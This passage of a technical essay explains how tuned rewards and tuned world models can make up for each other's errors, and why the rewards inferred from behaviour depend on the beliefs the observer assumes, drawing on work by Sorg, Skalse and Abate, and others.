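With the designer's reward, this bird ate about one worm in every 116,000 steps, far worse than a bird that moved at random. This may be because the model records how often each corridor end has held a worm, and so predicts a fair chance of a worm even at an end the bird has just left. The bird can therefore expect to do well by stepping in and out of the same end. But a worm stays where it is until it is eaten, so an empty end stays empty for as long as the bird keeps checking it.

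The tuned reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something the bird had not done recently. This drove the bird away from places it had just visited, and it ate a worm about every 13 steps. The bonus for doing something new partly made up for the bird's missing memory, but an agent that properly tracked where the worm might be ate one about every 9 steps.

The other experiment had a dark room in the middle of the grid. The room covered two squares that the bird's location sensor could not tell apart, and the bird assumed that its next location depended only on what the sensor showed now. It therefore expected to sometimes come out on the far side when it left the room. With the designer's reward, it kept going in and coming out on the side it had entered from.

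Here Sorg and colleagues let the reward depend on the bird's own recent prediction errors. They averaged the errors over time so that chance failures, such as a move that fails one time in ten, would tend to cancel out and persistent faults in the model would remain. The best weights were 0.267 on eating, −0.963 on model error and 0.047 on actions the bird had seldom tried. The last term encourages the bird to explore at the start, when its model is bad everywhere. With this reward the bird walked around the dark room and did almost as well as the best agent that avoids the room.

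| Worms eaten per step | Worms hidden from view | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 0.0044 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 |
| Tuned reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 |
| Comparison agent | 0.1153 (tracks where the worm may be) | 0.0903 (best agent that avoids the room) |

An agent that tracked its position inside the dark room could outperform the comparison agent by taking the short way through, but Sorg and colleagues did not report results for such an agent.

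### How far a reward can correct a model

In these two experiments, the reward had only two or three adjustable weights. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proved that a reward with a separate entry for every situation and action can overcome an arbitrarily poor model. Let $C(s,a)$ be any score for actions, with the best action scoring highest. Set the reward to

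$$r(s,a) = C(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} C(s',a').$$

An agent that plans with the wrong model $\hat{P}$ and this reward computes exactly $C$ as its long-run values, because the equation is the Bellman equation rearranged. If $C$ is the true $Q^*$, the reward is Gros and Zanon's modified cost with the sign reversed, though it was published nine years before theirs.

In a test of this result, the bird had a fixed map that left out the walls between the corridors. After each step, an algorithm adjusted the reward entries in the direction that seemed likely to increase the number of worms eaten. Birds that planned 0, 2 and 6 steps ahead all eventually reached the best possible rate, so the reward can correct for a bad model. But the bad map slowed learning by a factor of more than ten, and the bird that planned 0 steps ahead, which never used the map, learned fastest.

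Potential shaping would not have been enough. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, proves that shaping a reward has the same effect on a plan's total reward as adding a value to its final state, apart from a constant set by the starting state. Shaping can make up for a short planning horizon, since the final value can stand for everything beyond it. But it adds the same amount to any two plans of equal length that start and end in the same states, so it cannot correct the comparison if the planner misjudges one of the routes between them. A general reward can do so by penalizing a particular step along the way.

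### When compensation is silent

The designer has both rewards in these experiments, so anyone can read the designer's reward to learn what the bird is for, and compare it with the tuned reward to see what the tuning changed. In the thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, which develops this work, Sorg (2011) assumes throughout that designers understand their own preferences, and leaves the problem of finding out those preferences to others.

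Compensation becomes silent when people keep or read only the tuned reward, even if the tuning itself is unchanged. In the dark room example, the designer wanted worms and had no view about surprise. But a person who takes the tuned weights as a statement of what the designer wanted will conclude that avoiding surprise matters more than three times as much as eating. Sorg compares such a penalty on surprise to anxiety.

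The weight of −0.963 is labeled "model error", which might make a careful reader suspicious. The bird with the wrong map, by contrast, has a table with one number for each situation and action, and nothing in the table shows how much of a number is about worms and how much is about missing walls. The can robot's rescue penalty of 10 is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be a true penalty of 3 with a correction of 7, or a true penalty of 10 with no correction.

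It is sometimes possible to recover the designer's reward. If the tuning was exact, as in the equation above with $C = Q^*$, one can solve the agent's planning problem with the agent's own model to get $Q^*$, then subtract the discounted expected value of the next state under the true probabilities to get the designer's reward. This requires both the agent's model and the true probabilities, and it fails if the tuning corrected the agent's behaviour but not its values, as with the can robot.

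### Desires that offset mistaken beliefs

There is no record of the evaluative objective that shaped human desires. Singh and colleagues meant their framework to apply to animals as well, with reproductive success as $F$ and natural selection as the search for a good $r$.

In one of their simulations, an animal gains fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions on animals that learned by trial and error over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised hunger by 0.01 when the animal was not thirsty and by 0.05 when it was. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only one included some penalty for thirst, though too large a penalty made the animal drink when it should have been eating. So choosing rewards for the fitness they produce can lead to a dislike of thirst, even though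 $F$ doesn't include thirst.

This animal's dislike of thirst saved it from having to work out within one lifetime that drinking makes eating possible. It didn't correct a false belief, because the animal had no explicit world model. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, deal with mistaken beliefs directly. They ask why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake, when a creature that wanted only descendants and understood what led to them would leave more.

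In their model, an agent decides whether to eat. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability $p$, and if it refuses, with probability $q$. The agent forms an estimate $\delta$ of the difference $\Delta = p - q$ from imperfect evidence. It values survival at 1 and the act of eating at $y$, so it eats when $\delta + y > 0$. A slightly stronger taste for food changes its decision only in cases where it was almost undecided, which means where $\delta$ is close to $-y$. If eating is on average the better choice in those cases, selection favours the stronger taste. Provided that $\Delta$ tends to rise with $\delta$, the best taste satisfies

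$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \mid \delta = -y\right] = 0.$$

An agent that interprets its evidence correctly does not need a taste for food, because understanding what eating is good for would be enough to make it eat.

In one of their examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent knows it exactly. Refusing food always gives a one-in-three chance of survival, but the agent's evidence about this chance is pure noise, uniform between 0 and 1, so on average it overrates its chances without food. With no taste for food, the agent survives 50% of the time. With the best taste, $y = 1/3$, it survives 52.5% of the time, and with a correct belief it would survive 55.6% of the time. The desire makes up for less than half of the loss because $y$ is the same in every case, whereas the exact modified cost has a separate correction for each state and action.

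An observer can't infer the agent's mistake from its taste either. Suppose that when the agent estimates the advantage of eating as $\delta$, the true advantage averages $0.1 + 0.5\delta$. At the agent's typical estimate of 0.6, the true advantage averages 0.4, so the agent usually overrates food. But when it is undecided, at $\delta = 0$, eating is still better by 0.1 on average, so selection pushes it further towards eating, with $y = 0.2$.

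Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter may have good evidence about whether a particular hunt is dangerous but poor evidence about whether he can safely skip a meal, since a famine may follow years of plenty. Selection should then favour a hunter who relies largely on his own judgement about whether to hunt but feels a strong urge to eat a steak already in front of him. A single fixed liking for steak can't produce both behaviours, but a moderate liking combined with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten can. His utility for the same steak then depends on whether it is in front of him, because his errors differ between the two situations.

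Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change tastes more easily than it can improve beliefs. Small inherited differences in how much animals like carrots are easy to select among, however complicated the link between carrots and survival, while an inborn understanding of vitamin A would require far more. They point out that a summary of what people now know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide eating less well than taste does. They also show that the result holds even if selection chooses the best rule for interpreting evidence, as long as the agent must use one rule for everything. They admit that this restriction is unrealistic and use it to stand for the more plausible claim that the mind's rules are coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. The argument needs some limit of this kind, because an agent that always reasoned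 correctly from the right background knowledge would need no such tastes.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent reasons badly. Their agent draws the right conclusions from local evidence, such as where the prey is, but lacks facts that held throughout evolutionary history, such as the value of fatty food. They prove that a utility equal to offspring plus a term for the action can lead to the best choice given both kinds of information. The proof assumes, among other things, that different actions reinforce one another or at least don't interfere. Whether the agent reasons badly or lacks facts makes little difference to someone trying to infer what it believes and wants, because in either case its tastes contain information about the world.

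These models show that selection would favour such tastes under certain conditions. They don't show that any particular human taste arose this way, and the steaks are only illustrations. A deeper difficulty is that the engineer's case and the evolutionary case have different evaluative objectives. The bird's designer doesn't care about model error, so she can treat that weight as a correction. A person who enjoys food may not want reproductive success from life, so she has no similar reason to disregard the enjoyment, even if it first spread because it offset a mistake.

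Her own standard might instead be how good things feel when they happen. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, start from psychologists' reports that the utility people act on is routinely higher than the utility they then experience. They argue that natural selection could have separated the two. If it did, a person's choices reveal a planning objective, and her experience may be closer to the evaluative one.

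### World models tuned to serve the objective

Designers can also keep the reward and tune the world model. The standard approach is to train the model to fit recorded data as closely as possible, then give it to a planner. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues) describes the weakness of this approach, called *objective mismatch*. Training optimizes the model for accuracy, but the designer wants good decisions. A very accurate model may make its few mistakes in the states where decisions matter most, and a planner may choose actions that lead to those states because the mistakes make them look attractive. A less accurate model may do no harm if its errors are limited to states the agent never visits.

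One remedy is to weight the model's errors by their consequences. Gros and Zanon's modified cost corrects for the model's error in the average value of the next state. *Value-aware* training instead adjusts the model to make this error small, so the cost needs little or no correction. A model is *value-equivalent* to the real system, for a given set of value functions, if for every state and action it gives the right reward and the right average value of the next state under every function in the set.

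Such a model can be badly wrong about what will happen. Suppose a delivery drone reaches the right address half the time, worth 10, and returns to the depot with the parcel half the time, worth 0. A model that predicts the drone will always leave the parcel with a neighbour, worth 5, gives the right expected value, even though the drone never does this. Adding more value functions to the set rules out more of these models. A model that gives the right expected value for every possible function of the next state must have the true probabilities.

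### What a model needs for optimal decisions

Value-equivalence is more than a planner needs if the designer cares only about its choices. Anand, Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, worked out exactly what the model must get right when the planner uses the true cost. Recall that the advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is the extra long-run cost of taking action $a$ instead of the best one. Let $\hat{A}(s,a)$ be the advantage that the planner computes with its model. The planner has the same best actions as the real system if and only if there are two strictly increasing functions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both zero at zero, such that for all states and actions

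$$\alpha\big(A^*(s,a)\big) \;\le\; \hat{A}(s,a) \;\le\; \beta\big(A^*(s,a)\big).$$

The left-hand inequality prevents a bad action from looking like a best one. A designer who needs only one good action in each state could do without the right-hand inequality, which prevents a best action from looking bad. How well the model fits the data affects whether the inequalities hold only through its effect on the ranking of actions.

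In the maintenance crew example, the requirement can be loose. Under the true costs, a model in which patches fail with probability $\hat{p}$ gives patching an expected cost of $1 + 10\hat{p}$. The true probability is 0.5, so patching has an expected cost of 6, and the crew should replace the small pump, which costs 4 to replace, and patch the large one, which costs 8 to replace. Any $\hat{p}$ between 0.3 and 0.7 leads to both correct decisions. If replacing the small pump cost 5.50, the range would narrow to between 0.45 and 0.7. A model with $\hat{p} = 0.65$ would then lead to the correct decisions, but a model with $\hat{p} = 0.44$ would not, even though 0.44 is closer to the true probability.

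Anand and colleagues particularly criticise the common practice of predicting the average next state. If gusts are equally likely to blow a drone to the left or right of a pillar, its average position is inside the pillar, and a planner that relies on the average will reject a safe route. They report that models that predict the average can be locally optimal in some problems with smooth dynamics, such as tracking a target with a quadratic cost, but that this is not guaranteed in general.

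Accuracy still matters under this result, because a model with exactly the right probabilities always satisfies the condition. Accuracy and good decisions therefore conflict only when none of the available models can match the real system. As a practical test, the condition has the same drawback as the modified cost, because checking it requires the true value function. With finitely many states and actions, it also does little more than restate the requirement that both problems have the same best actions. It is more useful for explaining why a better fit may not improve control.

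### When both the reward and the model are tuned

Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy together, on one objective that never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. In a random environment, the model that maximises this objective is not the true one. It assigns each possible course of events $\tau$ the probability

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')},$$

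where $p$ is the true probability and $R$ is the total reward, which must be positive. If two outcomes are equally likely and are worth 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. It forecasts an average of 2.5, when the true average is 2.

Maximising the objective produces this optimism, which Eysenbach and colleagues found can help the agent explore in simple simulations. The objective also subtracts a penalty from the reward for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality, so it still doesn't overstate the real return. The model therefore contains some of the reward, and the penalty corrects for the model's errors. In larger control tasks, they found that the penalty hurt performance.

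*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) leaves the flawed model as it is and fits the reward to it. Its example is a simple video game in which a ship shoots at three targets. A hit earns 10 points, or 20 in the bullseye, and each shot subtracts 1. The agent's model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of the current one. The patch is too small to show both the target and the bullet beneath it, so the model predicts misshapen explosions that never occur in the real game.

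No record of real play can settle how many points a misshapen explosion is worth. A reward function could assign it any number and still be perfectly accurate about the game. The natural choice, a rule that looks for proper explosions, gives the malformed ones nothing, so the planner sees no benefit in hitting a target. Talvitie instead runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward function to predict the game's actual points from the model's imagined screen. For deterministic environments, and simulated plans that choose their actions without looking at the state, he proved that the average error in the planner's values is at most

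$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|r(s_t,a_t) - \hat{r}(z_t,a_t)\right|\,\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the game's real screen at step $t$, $z_t$ is the model's imagined one and $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward. The bound contains no separate term for the accuracy of the imagined screens.

Over 50 trials with the small patch, Talvitie's method scored about as well as planning with a perfect model. Planning with the correct scoring rule and a learned model failed, even when the model was trained to make its simulated games more stable. A reward function trained only on real screens also did poorly. The agent needed a reward function that was right about simulated events as well as the real game. Talvitie notes that a model unrelated to the real environment might predict the rewards best.

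### Why a tuned model is not a belief

A model trained to predict can be wrong, but its probabilities are still estimates of what will happen, so someone with different goals could use them. A model trained only to serve one objective doesn't provide such estimates. The drone never leaves parcels with neighbours, and the model's prediction that it will is only a way of representing the number 5. If the drone's owner decides that leaving parcels with neighbours is worthless, the model's forecast for the flight drops from 5 to 0, even though the drone's real prospects haven't changed.

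A model can also compensate for an error in the objective. Suppose the maintenance software records the cost of a failed patch as 5 when it is really 10. The computed cost of patching is then $1 + 5\hat{p}$, which equals the true figure of 6 only if $\hat{p}$ is 1. The software would make the right decisions while predicting that every patch fails. Someone who read $\hat{p}$ as a belief would think the software was far too pessimistic about patches, when the error was actually in the recorded cost of a failure.

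How much of a tuned model can be treated as the agent's beliefs depends on how the model was trained. A model that must support decisions for many objectives has less freedom to misrepresent the world, and one that must also fit observed data has even less. If an agent learned its model for a single purpose, the model's success at that purpose is weak evidence that its predictions are true.

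## Why an inferred reward depends on the beliefs assumed

When an observer is wrong about what a person believes, the reward he infers from her behaviour includes a correction for the difference between her actual beliefs and the beliefs he assumed. An engineer makes the same kind of change when he adjusts an objective to compensate for a wrong model, but he does it on purpose and can keep a copy of the original. The observer doesn't know he has made the change, and the person's behaviour doesn't reveal how much of the inferred reward is correction.

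### The lift with numbers

Suppose the woman who works on the fourth floor incurs a penalty of 4 for climbing the stairs and 1 for riding the lift, plus another 10 if the lift breaks down. She thinks it breaks down on half its trips, so she expects a penalty of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for riding it and takes the stairs.

The observer knows that she assigns a penalty of 4 to the stairs and 10 to a breakdown, but he doesn't know the penalty $\ell$ she assigns to the ride itself. He assumes she believes that the lift breaks down on one trip in ten, so he calculates its expected penalty as $\ell + 0.1 \times 10 = \ell + 1$. Since she takes the stairs, this must be at least 4, and he must conclude that $\ell$ is at least 3, when it is actually 1.

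The numbers match those for the maintenance crew's small pump, where an up-front cost of 5 gave the right expected cost as well as the right choice. The observer will arrive at 5 too if her choices are noisy enough to show how strongly she prefers the stairs. Under the softmax rule with $\sigma = 1$ (researchers call $\sigma$ the temperature), a difference of 2 in expected cost leads her to take the stairs on about 88% of mornings. He can work backwards from that frequency:

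$$\sigma \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.$$

He now knows that the lift's total disutility to her is 6. He subtracts 1 for the breakdowns he thinks she expects, which leaves 5 for the ride itself. Watching her for longer would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be too high by (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.

He doesn't have to blame the ride, either. If he is unsure about the other costs, several accounts fit her behaviour equally well:

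| Chance of breakdown she is assumed to expect | Ride | Breakdown | Stairs | Lift's expected cost minus stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (her real belief) | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

In the last three rows, she dislikes riding in lifts, dreads breakdowns, or doesn't mind the stairs. If he had assumed she expects a breakdown on 80% of trips, and kept her real costs for breakdowns and stairs, he would have put the cost of the ride at −2 and concluded she enjoys it.

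### Any beliefs can fit any behaviour

The same thing happens when choices have long-run consequences. For an agent that chooses by softmax and knows that its future choices will be noisy too, the values obey the *soft Bellman equation*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}.$$

The second part replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth version, which approaches the maximum as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive this version by assuming the person has a passing whim for or against each action, which she knows about and the observer does not. $V(s)$ is then the value she expects before she knows her whims.

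The denominator of the softmax rule is $\exp\{V(s)/\sigma\}$, so taking logarithms of the rule gives

$$\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Choice frequencies therefore reveal how each action's value compares with $V(s)$, but not the level of $V(s)$. Substituting for $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

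For any observed policy $\pi$ that gives every action a nonzero probability, any function $V$ of the state, and any world model $\hat{P}$, an agent with that world model and the reward on the left side of the equation will behave exactly as observed.

To check this, put the reward into the first part of the soft Bellman equation. The two sums over next states cancel, which leaves $Q(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. The second part then requires

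$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\{V(s)/\sigma\} = V(s) + \sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is true because the probabilities sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. So the arbitrary function $V$ solves the equation. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, which means that $V$ really is the agent's value function under this reward and these beliefs. Its softmax policy is $\exp\{(Q - V)/\sigma\}$, which equals $\pi$.

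The simplest choice is $V = 0$ everywhere, which gives $r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits perfectly. Under this reward, the woman likes doing whatever she does most often. It also fits whatever beliefs the observer ascribes to her, because if every state has the same value, she has no reason to care where her actions lead.

### The same equation as the modified cost

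Since $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$ is just $Q(s,a)$, the recipe has the same form as Gros and Zanon's modified cost:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat{c}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

One formula uses rewards and the other uses costs, but both start with the values that produce the behaviour and subtract whatever the assumed model will add back. The observer has even more freedom than the engineer, because behaviour determines only the difference $Q - V$, while the real system in the control problem determines both $Q^*$ and $V^*$.

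Write $P_b$ for the person's beliefs and $P_o$ for the beliefs the observer ascribes to her. Suppose he even gets her value function $V$ right. He will then infer

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P_b(s' \mid s,a) - P_o(s' \mid s,a)\right] V(s').$$

In the lift example, with no discounting, a breakdown has a value of −10 and a safe arrival a value of 0. The formula gives an error of (0.5 − 0.1) × (−10) = −4, which is the extra cost of 4 that he attributed to the ride. As with the modified cost, a small error in the probabilities matters most when the outcomes differ greatly in value.

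Counting unknowns shows how badly behaviour alone falls short. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a policy contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns behind it as

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|,$$

for the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs. The middle term is the number of unknown rewards when the observer already knows the reward for one action in each state. With ten states and three actions, the observer has 20 numbers from which to work out 321. The count is slightly too high, because the probabilities of the next states must sum to 1 for each state and action, but allowing for that still leaves 291.

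### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some of this freedom doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order in a given environment. They allow the reward $R(s,a,s')$ to depend on the next state as well as the present state and action. Two rewards give the same ranking if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

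- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state.
- *Next-state redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's different results but keeps their average the same under the transition probabilities.

Choosing a different $V$ in the recipe amounts to potential shaping. If the observer replaces $V$ with $V + h$, the reward changes by $h(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')$, which is the average effect of shaping with $\Phi = -h$. Guessing the temperature wrong is also harmless, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

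In the lift example, redistributing reward between the two outcomes can leave the woman's behaviour unchanged. She believes a breakdown and a safe arrival are equally likely, so she expects an average of −5 whether the reward is −10 for a breakdown and 0 for a safe arrival, or 0 for a breakdown and −10 for a safe arrival. If the odds really were even, an observer who picked the wrong reward would still rank her options correctly.

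That protection depends on the probabilities. If the lift really breaks down once in ten trips, the first reward averages −1 and the second −9. The trade between beliefs and rewards is harmful for the same reason. She behaves identically in the first two rows of the table, but at the true odds of one in ten, the first set of costs makes the lift better than the stairs (2 against 4) and the second makes it worse (6 against 4). An assistant that combined the true odds with the second set of costs would send her up the stairs when the lift would serve her better.

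### Whose beliefs are wrong

The calculated penalty for the ride depended only on the gap between what the woman believes and what the observer thinks she believes, not on the lift's actual record. That gap can arise because she is wrong about the lift or because he is, and each error needs a different remedy.

Suppose first that the lift breaks down once in ten trips, so she is mistaken. The observer knows the correct figure but wrongly assumes, as rational expectations would require, that she knows it too. Studying the maintenance records will only make him more confident in the wrong account of her preferences, so he needs evidence about how often she thinks the lift breaks down.

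Now suppose the lift really does break down on half its trips. She knows this because she has worked in the building for years, but he took his figure from the manufacturer's brochure. He again concludes that she dislikes riding in lifts, but this time he could correct his mistake by checking the maintenance records.

Suppose both of them wrongly believe that breakdowns happen half the time. If he knows how she values breakdowns and stairs, he will correctly infer that the ride lowers her reward by 1, because he has described her beliefs correctly, even though they are false. But if he also has to infer how she values breakdowns and safe arrivals, her choices will fit any rewards that have the same average at even odds, and the averages of those rewards may differ greatly at the real odds.

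### No tolerance for a wrong transition function

No observer describes a person's beliefs perfectly, so it matters whether a small mistake about them leads to only a small mistake about the reward. Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model *robust* to an error if an observer who makes that error is still guaranteed to infer a reward close to the true one. In their 2023 paper, "close" means the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

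By this standard, one common model is robust to many errors about how a person chooses. An observer who assumes softmax choice based on the ordinary $Q$ values will recover the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the person gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. But the model isn't robust to any error in the transition function. Neither is any other model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by next-state redistribution, including perfect optimality and the soft Bellman model above.

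Requiring exactly the same optimal policies is strict, so Skalse and Abate wrote that an observer with nearly correct transition probabilities would "presumably" infer a reward with similar policies, and left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that this is not guaranteed in general.

They first needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 100 are far apart numerically but rank policies identically, whereas a tiny reward and its negative are close but rank policies in opposite orders. So for each reward $R$, they consider every reward that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, and take the smallest, $\bar{R}$, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries.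 They then scale it to length 1 and compare:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{\bar{R}_1}{\|\bar{R}_1\|} - \frac{\bar{R}_2}{\|\bar{R}_2\|} \right\|.$$

If $\bar{R}$ is zero, it stays zero. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. (Perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart under this formula, though Skalse and Abate give about 0.5.) A small distance guarantees that someone who optimises one reward loses little as measured by the other, relative to the range of possible results. At the lift's odds of one in ten, the woman's real costs and the costs the observer inferred by blaming the ride are at distance 1, because they rank the only two options in opposite orders.

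The 2024 theorem concerns the same broad class of behavioural models. If the observer's transition function differs, however slightly, from the one the person acts on, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one.

The proof compares both transition functions with the one used to measure the distance between rewards, which we can take to be the real one. Since the observer's and the person's functions differ, at least one must be wrong. For any wrong function, there is a reward $R^\dagger$ that averages zero for every action under that function but not under the real one. An agent that plans with the wrong function therefore behaves identically under $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$, even though the two rewards are at distance 1 in the real environment.

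If the observer's function is wrong, both rewards fit the behaviour equally well in his model, and he may choose either. If the person's function is wrong, she behaves the same way with either reward. The observer must then give the same answer whichever reward she has, and any answer is at least 0.5 away from one of the two rewards.

For example, suppose the agent moves on a square grid that wraps around at the edges. The floor is slippery, so a step to the right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for leftward movements. Both average 1 for a step to the right, −1 for a step to the left and 0 for a step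 up or down, so an agent that believes the floor is slippery behaves the same way under both. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left. Skalse and Abate use a similar pair to explain the theorem.

In that example the two transition functions are very different, but a tiny difference can have the same effect. Suppose the woman's reward is 100 for each safe arrival by lift and −900 for each breakdown. If she thinks the lift breaks down on 10% of rides, these rewards average zero and don't affect her choice. If she thinks it breaks down on 11%, they average −10 per ride. Reversing the signs of both rewards wouldn't change her behaviour if she believed the rate was 10%, but at 11% the average would become +10.

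The reversed reward is absurd, since hardly anyone would enjoy getting stuck in a lift. The theorem includes it because the result is a worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who rules out enough rewards in advance, but not the true one, may escape the result. But the first reward could be realistic for a different choice, such as an operation with a large benefit and a one-in-ten risk of disaster. If a patient believes the risk is 11% and the observer assumes she believes 10%, he will misjudge her dislike of the operation itself by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Inferences about preferences are therefore least reliable where large gains and losses nearly balance.

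Ruling out rewards that depend on the next state prevents redistribution by itself from having any effect, but the observer can still change $V$ in the recipe. That change is harmless under his world model but generally not under the real one.

Assuming the wrong discount factor causes the same problem, and Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem about it. Suppose someone can go from A to C directly or through B, and we raise the reward for the step from A to B by 90 and lower the reward for the step from B to C by 100. The changes cancel if the discount factor is 0.9, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, but they make the route through B worse by 5 if it is 0.95. Larger changes of the same kind would have larger effects, so an observer who is slightly wrong about the person's discount factor can badly misjudge how much she likes B.

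A third theorem of theirs deserves less weight. They prove that if small changes in the reward lead to small changes in behaviour, as in the softmax models, then rewards with opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour. An observer who has only a limited sample of choices may confuse them. For instance, if the woman's reward for taking the lift is 0.01 lower than for taking the stairs, she takes the stairs 50.25% of the time at $\sigma = 1$, and if it is 0.01 higher, 49.75%. Their distance between these two rewards is the largest possible, because it divides out the strength of the preference, even though the woman would barely notice the difference.

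### Bounds under stronger assumptions

Other researchers have found conditions under which small errors stay small. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that watches an expert in one environment and then has to act in another. An example is a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a different car. The learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did, and is otherwise as random as possible. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any state and action, added up over next states. Compared with a learner whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own environment, the loss in total reward is at most

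$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a difference of 0.01 costs at most 0.9 out of a best possible total of 10. By the time $d$ reaches about 0.22, the bound is as large as the gap between the best and worst conceivable totals, so it guarantees nothing.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the bound concerns how well the learner's policy performs in its own environment, and the reward it infers may still be wrong. The result also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so a learner that visits roughly the same states as the expert earns roughly the same reward without knowing what the reward is. Viano and colleagues note that a learner can't recover the expert's true intention this way unless it trains in an environment close to the expert's.

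The expert must also be right about her own environment. If the woman wrongly fears the lift, a robot that copies her movements on her behalf will repeat her mistake and climb the stairs, incurring a penalty of 4 instead of the lift's 2.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, allow for a mistaken demonstrator and ask whether a better model of human behaviour always leads to a better estimate of the reward. They first show that when actions are continuous, an observer's model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real policy and the observer can still infer a badly wrong reward. Their construction raises the probability of actions in tiny ranges around those that appear in the data. Because the ranges are so narrow, the two policies remain close overall, but the observer sees only those actions and draws the wrong conclusion.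 Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen by accident, and it looks contrived, since the person's bias has to match the particular data the observer collected.

Their more hopeful result requires two assumptions. The reward depends on some parameters $\theta$, and exactly one setting of them fits the data best. In addition, the logarithm of each choice probability must curve downwards as $\theta$ varies, with a curvature of at least some constant $c > 0$. Then

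$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; D, \qquad D \;\le\; \frac{2|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the observer's estimate and $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those his model predicts. $\Delta_P$ is the largest difference between her beliefs and the ones he ascribes to her, measured in the same way as $d$. The squared error therefore grows at most in proportion to the error about beliefs.

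The constant $c$ measures how clearly choices reveal the reward. If the ride's cost is the only unknown in the lift example and $\sigma = 1$, the curvature is the product of the two choice probabilities. It is 0.25 when she is equally likely to take the lift or the stairs, about 0.1 when she takes the stairs 88% of the time and about 0.01 at 99%. The same $c$ must work for every state and every reward under consideration, so the bound can be very loose when a person's choices are nearly predictable.

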